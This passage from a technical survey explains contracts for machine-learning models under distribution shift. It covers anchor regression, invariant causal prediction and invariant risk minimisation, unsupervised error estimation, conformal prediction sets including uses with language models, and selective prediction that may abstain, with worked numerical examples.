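The condition E[v|x] = 0 also often fails because something unrecorded affects both the input and the output. For example, doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, mainly to severely ill patients, so patients who receive them die more often. A model trained in one hospital would learn this correlation, which would change in a hospital with a different prescribing policy.

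An instrumental variable A is a recorded quantity that affects x, is unrelated to the hidden cause, and has no effect on y except through x. For a single input,

cov(A, y) = w cov(A, x) + cov(A, v),

and the last term is zero by assumption, so

w = cov(A, y) / cov(A, x).

The method doesn't assume what the hidden cause is or how strongly it affects x and y. Designers can check that A and x are correlated, but they can't directly check that A is unrelated to v. If A and x are only weakly correlated, the ratio's denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes very unstable. With several instruments, two-stage least squares first predicts x from the instruments and then regresses y on the predicted x.

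Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example that is easy to work through. Let A be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let h be a hidden variable. Then

x = A + h + noise, and y = x + 2h + noise,

where h and both noise terms are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Both covariances in the ratio equal 1, so the instrument gives the true coefficient, w = 1. Least squares gives 5/3, because it credits x with part of the effect of h.

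Limited-information maximum likelihood is another way to use instruments. It specifies the equation of interest and how that equation's inputs depend on the instruments, but not the other equations that a model of the whole economy would need. It assumes normally distributed errors and chooses the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. These are in effect the coefficients whose residuals the instruments explain least. With one input and one instrument, it gives the same ratio as above. It is usually less biased than two-stage least squares when there are many weak instruments.

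### Choosing how large a shift to cover

The true coefficient is not always the best one for prediction. In the example above, suppose that in use a fixed shift t replaces A in the equation for x. A prediction bx then has an expected squared error of

(1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1.

With b = 1, this equals 5 for every t, so the instrumental-variables estimate supports a contract that covers unlimited shifts in x. With the least-squares coefficient of 5/3, the error starts at 3.2 and exceeds 5 only when t is above 2. Designers who expect t to stay below 2 would therefore get a lower error from least squares and wouldn't need the extra protection.

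Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression to cover the cases in between. An anchor is a recorded variable that the rest of the system does not influence, such as the hospital or the year in which the data were collected. Anchor regression splits the residual into the part that a linear function of the anchors can predict and the part that it can't, and minimises

E[(unpredictable part)²] + γ E[(predictable part)²].

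Setting γ = 1 gives least squares. As γ grows, the solution approaches the instrumental-variables estimate. In the example it is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), so γ = 5 gives 9/7, or about 1.29. The expected squared errors are:

| Shift t | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2.24 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

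Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the minimised quantity equals the worst expected squared error over all shifts in the directions in which the anchors moved the training data, up to √γ times as strong as in training. For γ = 5, the limit in the example is a shift of √5, or about 2.24, and the minimised quantity is 4.4, as in the table. Anchor regression is unusually close to a complete contract because it has a stated uncertainty set and a guaranteed error that designers can estimate without any data from p*.

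The proof assumes a linear system whose noise has the same distribution in training and in use. It allows the anchors to act directly on y or on the hidden variable, which would disqualify them as instruments. In that case, designers can't recover the true coefficient, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee doesn't apply if p* shifts in a direction in which the anchors never moved the training data.

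The direction of the shift matters for causal models too. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable instead of x. A model given the true causal coefficient had a larger error than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

Econometricians had used the same formulas for decades without this interpretation. Their K-class estimators, which have one parameter k, include least squares, two-stage least squares and limited-information maximum likelihood. For k below 1, each is anchor regression with γ = 1/(1 − k). In *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, Jakobsen and Peters (2020) use this link to prove that these estimators are optimal for prediction under bounded shifts. The result doesn't cover limited-information maximum likelihood, because its k is at least 1 and so corresponds to no finite γ. Jakobsen and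 Peters also propose a way to choose k from the data, by minimizing prediction error among the coefficients that a statistical test can't distinguish from the causal one.

### Searching for inputs with a stable relationship

Anchor regression keeps all the inputs and adjusts their coefficients. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, instead look for a subset of inputs whose relationship with y is the same in every environment, or condition under which data were collected. They assume that, for some set S*, y is a fixed linear function of the inputs in S* plus noise, and that the noise is independent of those inputs and has the same distribution in every environment. The direct causes of y form such a set, as long as no intervention acts on y itself and no hidden variable interferes. The inputs may otherwise change in any way, and nobody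 needs to know which of them changed.

The method tests every subset of the inputs. In one version, it fits a single regression on each subset, using all the data, and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment. It then keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset the test accepts. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene varied more when researchers had knocked out other genes, so the test rejected the empty subset. Once the regression included a particular second gene, the difference was no longer significant.

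If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every input kept belongs to S*. This is because the test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, no input outside S* can appear in every accepted subset. With only one environment, the test usually also accepts the empty subset, so the method keeps no inputs and makes no false claim.

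This guarantee is about causes and doesn't limit the error on p*. The method may keep only some of the inputs in S*, and Peters and colleagues point out that an incomplete set of direct causes may not predict equally well in every environment. A designer who wants a prediction contract has to use a whole accepted subset and assume that the subset's relationship with y stays the same in use.

The search also takes a lot of computation, since there are about a million subsets of 20 inputs and over a trillion subsets of 40. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear relationships, so no fast algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. The paper also gives an efficient method that relies on additional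 conditions.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets of pixels makes little sense, since no individual pixel causes a picture to show a cow. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried to extend the idea to neural networks that learn their own features. Their motivating example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows in one set of pictures stand in pasture and 90% in another, the link between cows and pasture varies, which is evidence that the classifier should ignore the pasture.

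Invariant risk minimisation splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final layer w, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing R_e for the risk in training environment e, it solves

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: for this Φ, w has the lowest possible R_e in every environment e.

The constraint excludes features that would need a different final layer in different environments. Because the problem is hard to solve exactly, Arjovsky and colleagues use a practical version that replaces the final layer with a single multiplier s, fixed at 1:

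minimise Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(s·Φ)/ds at s = 1)²].

The penalty is zero when small changes in the scale of the predictions can't reduce the risk in any environment. The constant λ sets how much invariance matters relative to average accuracy.

Invariant Risk Minimization gives an example in which x₁ causes y and y causes x₂. The input x₁ has variance σ², y equals x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and x₂ equals y plus noise of variance 1. The value of σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best predictor from both inputs gives x₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A predictor that uses x₁ alone is invariant, with a coefficient of 1 in both. If x₂ can take any value in a new environment, only the invariant predictor has a bounded error. Invariant causal prediction can't find it, because the noise in y differs between the environments.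 Distributionally robust training over the two environments doesn't find it either, because it amounts to reweighting them and still relies on x₂. When nothing changes, however, the invariant predictor is less accurate, with a mean squared error of 10 in the first environment, compared with 0.91 for the best predictor from both inputs.

### When invariant risk minimisation fails

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) explains that the single multiplier allows exactly the same predictors as a full linear final layer. Each environment therefore adds only one equation, and a model with many coefficients can satisfy a few equations in many ways.

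*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed relationship with the label, while the relationship of others, called environmental features, varies between environments. Both kinds are normally distributed around a mean that changes sign with the label. The model assumes unlimited data from each environment, so sampling error doesn't affect the results. If the observed inputs are a linear function of these features, invariant risk minimization finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its optimal solution relies on environmental features.

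For example, suppose there are one stable feature with mean ±1 and two environmental features, all with variance 1, and the two labels are equally common. The environmental features have means ±(3, 1) in one training environment and ±(1, 3) in the other. Each varies between environments, but their sum has mean ±4 in both, so it looks stable. A classifier that combines this sum with the stable feature is right 99.9% of the time in both environments, compared with 84% for the stable feature alone. It also satisfies the constraint, so the method selects it. In a new environment where the environmental features' relationship with the label is reversed, with means ∓(3, 1), this classifier is right only 1% of the time. A third training environment of that kind would have ruled it out.

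For non-linear models, extra training environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features for inputs near the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained model for all other inputs. When there are many environmental features, nearly all the training data lie near the training environments, so the penalty is close to zero. In an environment far enough from those in training, the predictor gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model on almost every input. If the environmental correlations are strongly reversed there, its error rate can exceed 97%. The same argument applies to several later variants of the method.

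These results show that a bad solution can satisfy the objective, which undermines the contract even though they don't show that training a real network will find that solution. In the linear case, designers would have to assume that they have more environments than environmental features, and nobody knows how to count such features in photographs. Designers also need data sorted into environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a variant, ZIN, that learns the sorting from auxiliary information about each example, but designers then have to assume that this information is suitable.

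### Whether partial specification scales

Amodei and colleagues left open whether partially specified models only work in simple situations or only give conservative predictions. The largest test of anchor regression so far suggests that its computation scales well but its guarantee does not yet. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used records of about 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They treated the database as the anchor and tested only on databases left out of training. Besides testing the linear method, they introduced anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to a large collection of small decision trees. Training 1,000 trees on a million observations takes about a minute or less on a 32-core machine.

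With a suitable γ, the penalty reduced the boosted models' squared error by about 1% on four databases and about 3% on data from a Chinese children's hospital. The models were predicting creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, a day ahead. These gains matter more than their size suggests because, for some databases, a hospital training only on its own patients would need about twice as many patients to match the model with the penalty as to match the one without it.

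Choosing γ in advance was difficult. When Londschien and colleagues chose it by leaving out one training database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, too small for the most unusual hospitals. The theory also assumes that data are equally noisy everywhere, but errors differed between databases by far more than the penalty changed them. The penalty still helped when the anchors were diagnosis codes. Staff usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so the codes break the rule that nothing else in the system may influence an anchor. This result is encouraging for practice, but it means the theory doesn't fully explain the gains.

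The guarantee covers linear models and, in more recent work, some models that first apply a non-linear transformation to the inputs. Anchor boosting has no comparable guarantee. Its inputs were also 100 to 200 summary features, such as average heart rate, that researchers had prepared from variables doctors already understand. Raw images and text do not come with such features, and invariant risk minimisation has no guarantee for them.

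Even in intensive care, the protection was limited for the most unusual patients. All the data from the other databases were about as useful for predicting creatinine or lactate at the children's hospital as records from 100 of its own patients.

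## Promising an honest estimate of the error rate

A hospital can plan around a model that does badly on its patients if it knows how badly. If the model misdiagnoses 1% of patients, doctors may let it sort routine cases. If it misdiagnoses 15%, they will check every case or stop using it. A weaker contract therefore allows the risk on p* to be high and guarantees only that the designers' estimate of that risk is accurate.

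With 1,000 labelled examples from p*, designers could measure the error rate directly. But Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, point out that fresh labels are expensive and slow to collect, especially when the distribution keeps changing. Unlabelled inputs accumulate for free whenever the system runs. Unsupervised risk estimation is the attempt to estimate the error rate from these inputs, without fresh labels.

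In their Future of Life Institute workshop talk *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016) defined the task by its input, "unlabeled examples and model", and its output, an "estimate of labeled accuracy". They doubted that a low average error is enough, because an adversary, or an agent that maximises the model's output, could steer the system towards the few inputs the model gets wrong.

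### Three independent views

Some assumption is unavoidable, because unlabelled inputs give no information about p*(y|x). In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) assume that each input splits into three parts, called views, that are independent of one another given the correct label. They do not assume that p* resembles p0. Suppose a system identifies vehicles from a photograph, a sound recording and a radar reading. Once we know that a vehicle is a lorry, the photograph must give us no further information about the sound recording or the radar reading.

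The loss must also split across the views:

ℓ = A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y).

Each f scores the label y using one view, and A(x) does not depend on y. The usual logarithmic loss has this form when a model adds up the scores from three neural networks, one per view, and converts the totals into probabilities.

Designers can average A(x) over unlabelled data. They also need π_j, the share of inputs whose correct label is j, and the average score that view v gives to label i when the correct label is j. Write that average as M_v(i, j). The risk is then

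R(p*) = E[A(x)] − Σ_j π_j [M₁(j, j) + M₂(j, j) + M₃(j, j)].

Independence makes it possible to find these quantities without labels. For any three labels a, b and c,

E[f₁(x₁, a) f₂(x₂, b) f₃(x₃, c)] = Σ_j π_j M₁(a, j) M₂(b, j) M₃(c, j).

The left side is an average over unlabelled inputs. With k labels, such averages form a k × k × k cube of numbers. Tensor factorisation breaks the cube into k simple components, one for each label. This is the method of moments again, with the label as the hidden quantity.

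The factorisation does not determine which component belongs to which label. If people swapped the names of the digits 0 and 1, the pictures would stay the same. Steinhardt and Liang therefore choose the matching that gives the lowest risk. Their estimate is correct if the model's scores still favour the right labels on average, and too low otherwise.

The number of unlabelled examples needed grows as 1/ε² for an error of ε in the estimated quantities, and roughly with the cube of the number of labels. It also grows when a label is rare or when the views barely distinguish between labels, but it does not depend on the size of the input. If the views carry no information about the label, no amount of data is enough.

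Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits. They built each picture from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, so that the independence assumption held by construction. They trained a model on 10,000 of these pictures and changed the brightness of the test pictures by a factor that depended on the distance from the centre. A parameter a, from 0 to 10, set the strength of the distortion. At a = 5, the factor differed about 148-fold between the centre and a corner. With 10,000 unlabelled test pictures, the method estimated the risk accurately.

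They also used the estimated risk to retrain the model without new labels. Under slight distortion, the retrained model did worse than the original. Under heavy distortion, it did about as well as a model trained on labelled pictures from the test distribution. The method generally still worked when the original model had only 300 labelled examples, but the results varied more.

These experiments show that the algebra works when the assumption is true, but natural data may not satisfy it. For instance, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, so the top of a 4 gives information about the bottom. Steinhardt and Liang can allow for this if the views are independent given both the digit and the style, and if the model's scores can be extended to tell the styles apart. They left open whether the method still works when the views remain somewhat dependent.

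### A worked example with three predictors

Suppose three predictors sort examples into two classes by answering +1 or −1, their errors are independent, and each errs equally often on both classes. Let b be a predictor's accuracy minus its error rate, so an accuracy of 80% gives b = 0.6. For any two predictors, the average product of their answers is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, and under these assumptions it equals the product of their values of b.

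Suppose the average products on unlabelled data are 0.48 for predictors 1 and 2, 0.42 for 1 and 3, and 0.56 for 2 and 3. Then

b₁² = (0.48 × 0.42) / 0.56 = 0.36,

so b₁ is 0.6 or −0.6. If each predictor beats chance, b₁ = 0.6, b₂ = 0.48/0.6 = 0.8 and b₃ = 0.42/0.6 = 0.7. The accuracies are therefore 80%, 90% and 85%. Without the assumption about chance, accuracies of 20%, 10% and 15% would fit equally well.

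Comparing the predictors in pairs is enough here only because each predictor errs equally often on both classes. Otherwise there are seven unknowns, two error rates for each of the three predictors and the share of one class. The three average answers and the three average products of pairs provide only six measurements, so the designers also need the third moment, which is the average product of all three answers.

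Shared errors make the estimates too optimistic. Suppose 10% of the inputs in use are misleading pictures that all three predictors get wrong, and the rest are as before. The true accuracies fall to 72%, 81% and 76.5%. But the predictors always agree on the misleading pictures, so the average products rise to 0.532, 0.478 and 0.604. The same formula now estimates the accuracies at 82.4%, 91.0% and 86.8%, which is higher than before the misleading pictures were added.

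Three predictors cannot reveal whether their errors are dependent, because three equations can fit almost any three products. A fourth predictor would give six products for four unknowns, which allows a check, but the check misses the dependence if all four are equally accurate. Independence is a strong assumption for networks trained on the same data, because they often make the same mistakes.

### Estimates from a network's confidence

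Most inputs do not come in three independent views, and later methods use the outputs of ordinary networks instead. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the network's average confidence, but networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, as the speech recogniser did on noisy recordings.

Garg and colleagues correct for this with a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of held-out examples below it equals the error rate on those examples. They then estimate the error rate on p* as the share of new inputs below the threshold. For a recogniser that gets 1% of held-out pictures wrong, the threshold cuts off the 1% with the lowest confidence. If 4% of a customer's pictures fall below it, the estimated error rate is 4%.

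On new photographs collected for the standard ImageNet categories, the estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 points when average confidence was used as the estimate. Both methods used confidences that had undergone a standard recalibration on held-out data. The method did much worse when the test pictures showed subclasses absent from training, with average errors ranging from 6.6 to 18.3 points on four such datasets, but it still beat the alternatives.

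Garg and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every such method. Suppose designers know p0 completely and know the distribution of inputs under p*. They can determine the error rate of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions about the shift determine p*(y|x) uniquely. Knowing p*(y|x) would also let them work out the best classifier for p*, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best classifier.

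A medical test shows the difficulty. In training, half of the patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. A model that predicts illness after every positive test has an error rate of 20%. At a new clinic, the share of positive tests drops from 60% to 36%. There are at least two explanations:

- Illness is rarer, but the test behaves as before on ill and on healthy patients. This is called label shift. Then 10% of patients are ill, and the error rate is 28%.
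- Each test result means the same as before, so this is covariate shift. Then the error rate is 17%.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so an estimator that uses only those data cannot be right in both. It also cannot detect that a customer counts vans as cars.

### Agreement between networks

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a pattern that designers can partly check without labels, described in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Earlier researchers had plotted the accuracy of many models on p0 against their accuracy on p*, and found that the points often lay close to a straight line after a standard rescaling, the probit transform Φ⁻¹. Drawing that line needs labels from p*. Baek and colleagues made the same kind of plot for how often pairs of networks agree, which needs no labels, and found almost the same line.

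For CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test pictures for a standard dataset, the agreement line was

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on p*) = 0.857 Φ⁻¹(accuracy on p0) − 0.205.

A network with 95% accuracy on p0 should therefore have 88.6% accuracy on p*. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%. A refined version of the method had an average error of 1.1 percentage points on this dataset.

The agreement points were widely scattered for photographs of cancer tissue from different hospitals and for pictures from wildlife cameras, and the average error of the estimates was about 5 percentage points. But designers can see the scatter without labels and know not to trust the estimate, a warning that confidence-based methods don't provide.

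Baek and colleagues observed this close fit when they tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts, but they did not prove that it must hold and had no theory of why the two lines coincide. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the lines differ. A contract based on this method would have to assume that a pattern from past shifts will also hold for the next one.

### An upper bound from a critic

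An estimate that is right on average can still be too low for a particular shift. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore look for an upper bound on the error rate. They start from the identity that a classifier h's error rate on p* equals its error rate on p0 plus a gap, which is how much more often h disagrees with the true labels on p* than on p0.

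The designers cannot measure that gap, so they train a second classifier, the critic, to make a similar gap as large as possible. The critic tries to agree with h on inputs from p0 and to disagree with it on inputs from p*. If the critic's gap is at least as large as the true one, then

R(p*) ≤ R(p0) + critic's gap,

plus an allowance for sampling error. Ben-David and colleagues' bound has to cover all pairs of classifiers. Rosenfeld and Garg fix one member of the pair, which usually gives a much smaller number, and replace the unknown λ with the assumption about the critic. They argue that the true labels were not chosen to make h fail, whereas the critic was.

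They compared the methods on 11 image datasets. The figures below leave out networks trained to make p0 and p* look alike:

| Method | Average error of the estimate (points) | Tests in which the true error rate was no higher than the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic, without the sampling allowance | 8.3 | 76% |
| Critic, full bound | 15.0 | 99% |

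Thresholded confidence gives the closest estimates on average, but it underestimated the error rate in 70% of the tests. The critic's bound is better for a contract, although it often overstates the error rate considerably. The bound is especially loose when there are few test inputs. Some datasets had only 68. With that few, the sampling allowance alone is about 19 percentage points at 99% confidence, even with 10,000 held-out examples from p0.

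The bound is less reliable for networks trained to make inputs from p0 and p* hard to tell apart, because this also makes it hard for the critic to behave differently on them. The bound held in only 75% of the tests on these networks. It can also fail if the critic's training stops short of the largest gap. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that an underestimated gap makes the bound look tighter when it may be invalid.

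### Prediction sets

In conformal prediction, the designers choose an error rate in advance. The system then gives a prediction set, a set of possible answers that leaves out the true one at that rate. The set is larger when the model's prediction is more uncertain.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a designer wants 90% coverage and has 99 labelled pictures that the model did not see in training. The steps are:

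1. For each picture, compute a score of one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, for n examples and a miss rate of α, take the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new picture, include every label whose score is no higher than that threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

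This works because, if the new picture and the other 99 all come from the same distribution, the new picture's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. Ties between scores can only raise this chance.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The argument holds for any model, though a poor model produces large sets. Conformal prediction therefore makes roughly the same assumption as the implicit contract, but guarantees a chosen miss rate instead of an accurate single answer.

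### What the average leaves out

The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over all inputs. Suppose 90% of pictures are taken by day, and the sets contain the right label for 95% of day pictures but only 45% of night pictures. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets the guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score above tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often.

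Designers can calibrate separately for day and night if they know the groups and have labelled examples of each. They cannot extend this to every possible input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that, when the data are continuous, a method that guarantees 90% coverage at each input without assumptions about the distribution must give numerical prediction intervals of infinite average length. More recent work, such as *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), therefore develops guarantees that are stronger than an average over all inputs but weaker than a guarantee for each one.

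The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, the true coverage of a particular threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 examples, this falls to about 1 point.

### Prediction sets under distribution shift

The average coverage no longer holds when the mix of inputs changes. For the street camera that takes 60% of its pictures at night, coverage in the example above falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 45% = 65%.

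Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee with importance weights. Each calibration score counts in proportion to its weight, so the threshold becomes a weighted quantile. The new input also has a weight, which the method assigns to an infinite score because the true score is unknown. If an unfamiliar input's weight exceeds 10% of the total, a 90% set has to include every possible answer, which keeps the guarantee but makes the set useless.

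The experimenters tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary intervals with a target of 90% had an average coverage of 90.2% without a shift, but only 82.2% after a covariate shift. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%, though it varied more between splits because the effective sample was smaller. The experimenters used the true weights, which they knew because they had created the shift. Designers usually have to estimate the weights from unlabelled data, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

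Adaptive conformal inference does without any assumption about the data. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) for predictions made one after another, such as daily forecasts. After each outcome, it adjusts the miss rate α_t that it uses to build the next set:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a small step size, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss therefore makes the next set larger, and a hit makes it slightly smaller. If α_t falls below 0, the set includes every answer and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. So α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the steps over T predictions gives

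|average miss rate − α| ≤ (1 + γ)/(γT).

With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 predictions, the miss rate is within about 1 percentage point of the target, even if an adversary chooses the data.

This guarantee is weaker than it may appear. A forecaster who gave every possible answer on nine days out of ten and no answer on the tenth would also achieve 90% coverage. Misses can also cluster. Starting from α_t = 0.1 with γ = 0.01, the method can miss 12 times in a row before its sets include every possible answer, and those 12 days may be the ones that matter most. The method also needs the correct answer after each prediction, which is realistic for weather forecasts but not for unlabeled pictures.

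*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds that hold over shorter periods and adapt to the size of the shift. A similar earlier bound for the original method required designers to know that size in advance, among other assumptions. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much cumulative error the long-run guarantee adds.

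### Uses with language models

A language model can give so many different answers that listing all the plausible ones is rarely practical, so researchers have filled the set with claims from an answer instead of whole answers. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) builds on a 2024 method by Mohri and Hashimoto, which splits an answer into factual claims, gives each a risk score, and keeps only those below a threshold.

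The calibration follows the same ranking argument. Suppose people have checked every claim in 99 answers. For each answer, the designer records the lowest risk score of any false claim, or infinity if there is none. The 10th smallest of these 99 values becomes the threshold, and the designer deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or above it. In at least 90% of new answers, on average, all the remaining claims will be true. A filter that deleted everything would also meet this guarantee, and the risk scores determine how much of the answer is kept.

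"True" here means accepted by the checker. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), the checker can be a trained model that scores how well a reference text supports a claim. A claim counts as correct if its score exceeds a fixed threshold, so the checker's mistakes carry over into the guarantee.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds conformal prediction to a method for classifying statements in language models, because the classifier's raw scores are not meaningful measures of confidence. Each statement gets a set of labels. A single label indicates a confident classification, several labels indicate uncertainty, and an empty set means that the statement is too unusual to fit any class.

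*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) keeps whole answers and considers sets of sampled answers that should contain at least one correct answer with a stated probability. The standard method uses a single threshold for all prompts, so good coverage on easy prompts can hide poor coverage on hard ones. The set can contain only answers the model generates, so if none of the sampled answers is correct for 15% of prompts, no threshold can give 90% coverage.

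## Promising a correct answer or none

The contract in the last section lets a model give wrong answers as long as the designers know how many. A stricter contract lets the system abstain by outputting "don't know", but guarantees that the answers it gives are always or nearly always correct. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

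### Steering towards the errors

Liang and colleagues sum up their doubt about average error as "Agents maximize, adversaries minimize". A 1% error rate describes inputs that arrive without regard to the model's mistakes. But a spammer can try variations of a banned picture until one gets past the filter. With a 1% error rate, this takes about 100 attempts on average. The spammer can then send the successful picture a million times, and the filter's error rate on those copies is 100%.

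An agent can do the same without ill intent. Suppose an engineering program searches for a bridge design that a learned model approves as safe. Only 0.1% of the candidate designs are safe. The model approves all of these and 1% of the unsafe ones, so its error rate over all candidates is about 1%. But the search returns only approved designs, and about 91% of those are unsafe.

### Answering where every consistent rule agrees

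A one-dimensional example shows how a system can avoid this. Suppose each input is a number, and the correct label is negative below some unknown threshold and positive above it. The largest training input labelled negative is 3, and the smallest labelled positive is 5, so the threshold could be anywhere between them. Wherever it is, 2 is negative and 9 is positive, but the label of 4 depends on the threshold's exact position. The system therefore abstains on inputs between 3 and 5 and labels all others.

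The contract assumes that the correct rule is a threshold, that it stays the same in use, and that the training labels are right. Under these assumptions, it guarantees that every answer the system gives is correct. This is because the correct rule is among those that fit the training data, so when all of those rules give the same answer, that answer is correct. The proof doesn't use the test distribution p*, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary picks every input.

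However, the adversary can make the system abstain on every test input by choosing only inputs between 3 and 5. Designers can limit how often the system abstains only by assuming something about p*. If 1,000 inputs are drawn from p0 and 999 of them form the training set, the remaining one can fall in the gap only if it is the largest negative or the smallest positive of the 1,000. The probability of this is at most 2 in 1,000, so the system abstains on at most 0.2% of inputs from p0, on average over training sets. If no input is more than 20 times as likely under p* as under p0, the system abstains on at most 4% of inputs from p*.

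Thresholds are unusually easy. When the rules are more complicated, those that fit the training data can disagree almost everywhere. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result that a learner that never makes an error and rarely abstains needs an exponential number of examples even for rectangles, and even when p0 and p* are the same uniform distribution.

### Limiting the number of refusals

A system that learns as it goes can learn from the inputs it refuses to answer. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proposed a framework in which an adversary may choose every input. The learner either predicts the output to within ε or says "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct output, possibly with noise. One inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure. If the true rule belongs to a known class H, the contract guarantees that a run fails with probability at most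 δ and that the number of refusals stays below a fixed limit.

When H is finite and there is no noise, the learner needs to refuse at most |H| − 1 times. It keeps a list of the rules that fit everything so far and refuses whenever they disagree. It then sees the correct output, which eliminates at least one rule. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one regular starts fights and another always prevents them. With 10 regulars, there are 90 possible pairs, so a learner needs at most 89 refusals to predict which groups will fight. Memorising the outcome for each group could take 1,024 refusals.

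The limit on refusals can also be very large or not exist. For rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold together, such as "the patient has a fever, a cough and no rash", a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes when there are n possible conditions, but a learner that must never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) refusals, or about a million for 40 conditions. If the rule is a threshold that can be any real number, an adversary can always choose another input in the range where the threshold could still lie, so the number of refusals has no limit.

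The learner must refuse to answer more often when the data are noisy. To predict a coin's chance of landing heads to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it needs to refuse ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) times, which is 738 times for an accuracy of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Since the guarantee covers any sequence of inputs, it also covers systems, like Bottou's website, whose decisions affect their future data. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between routes. The best route costs 12, but the agent starts with one that costs 13. A standard regression on the costs seen so far estimates the best route's cost at 14, so the agent never tries it and never finds the mistake. A learner that identifies which costs its data determine would mark that route's cost as unknown, and the agent could then explore it.

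### Unanimous prediction

Listing every consistent rule is impossible when there are infinitely many. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) avoid the need to do so for semantic parsing, which translates a question into a formal database query. They assume that each word always contributes the same symbols to the query, so "Ohio" contributes OH wherever it appears. A model is then a matrix M whose entries give the number of times each word produces each symbol.

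The training data limit which matrices are possible. If the rows of S count the words in each training question and the rows of T count the symbols in its query, the consistent models are

C = {M ≥ 0 : SM = T}.

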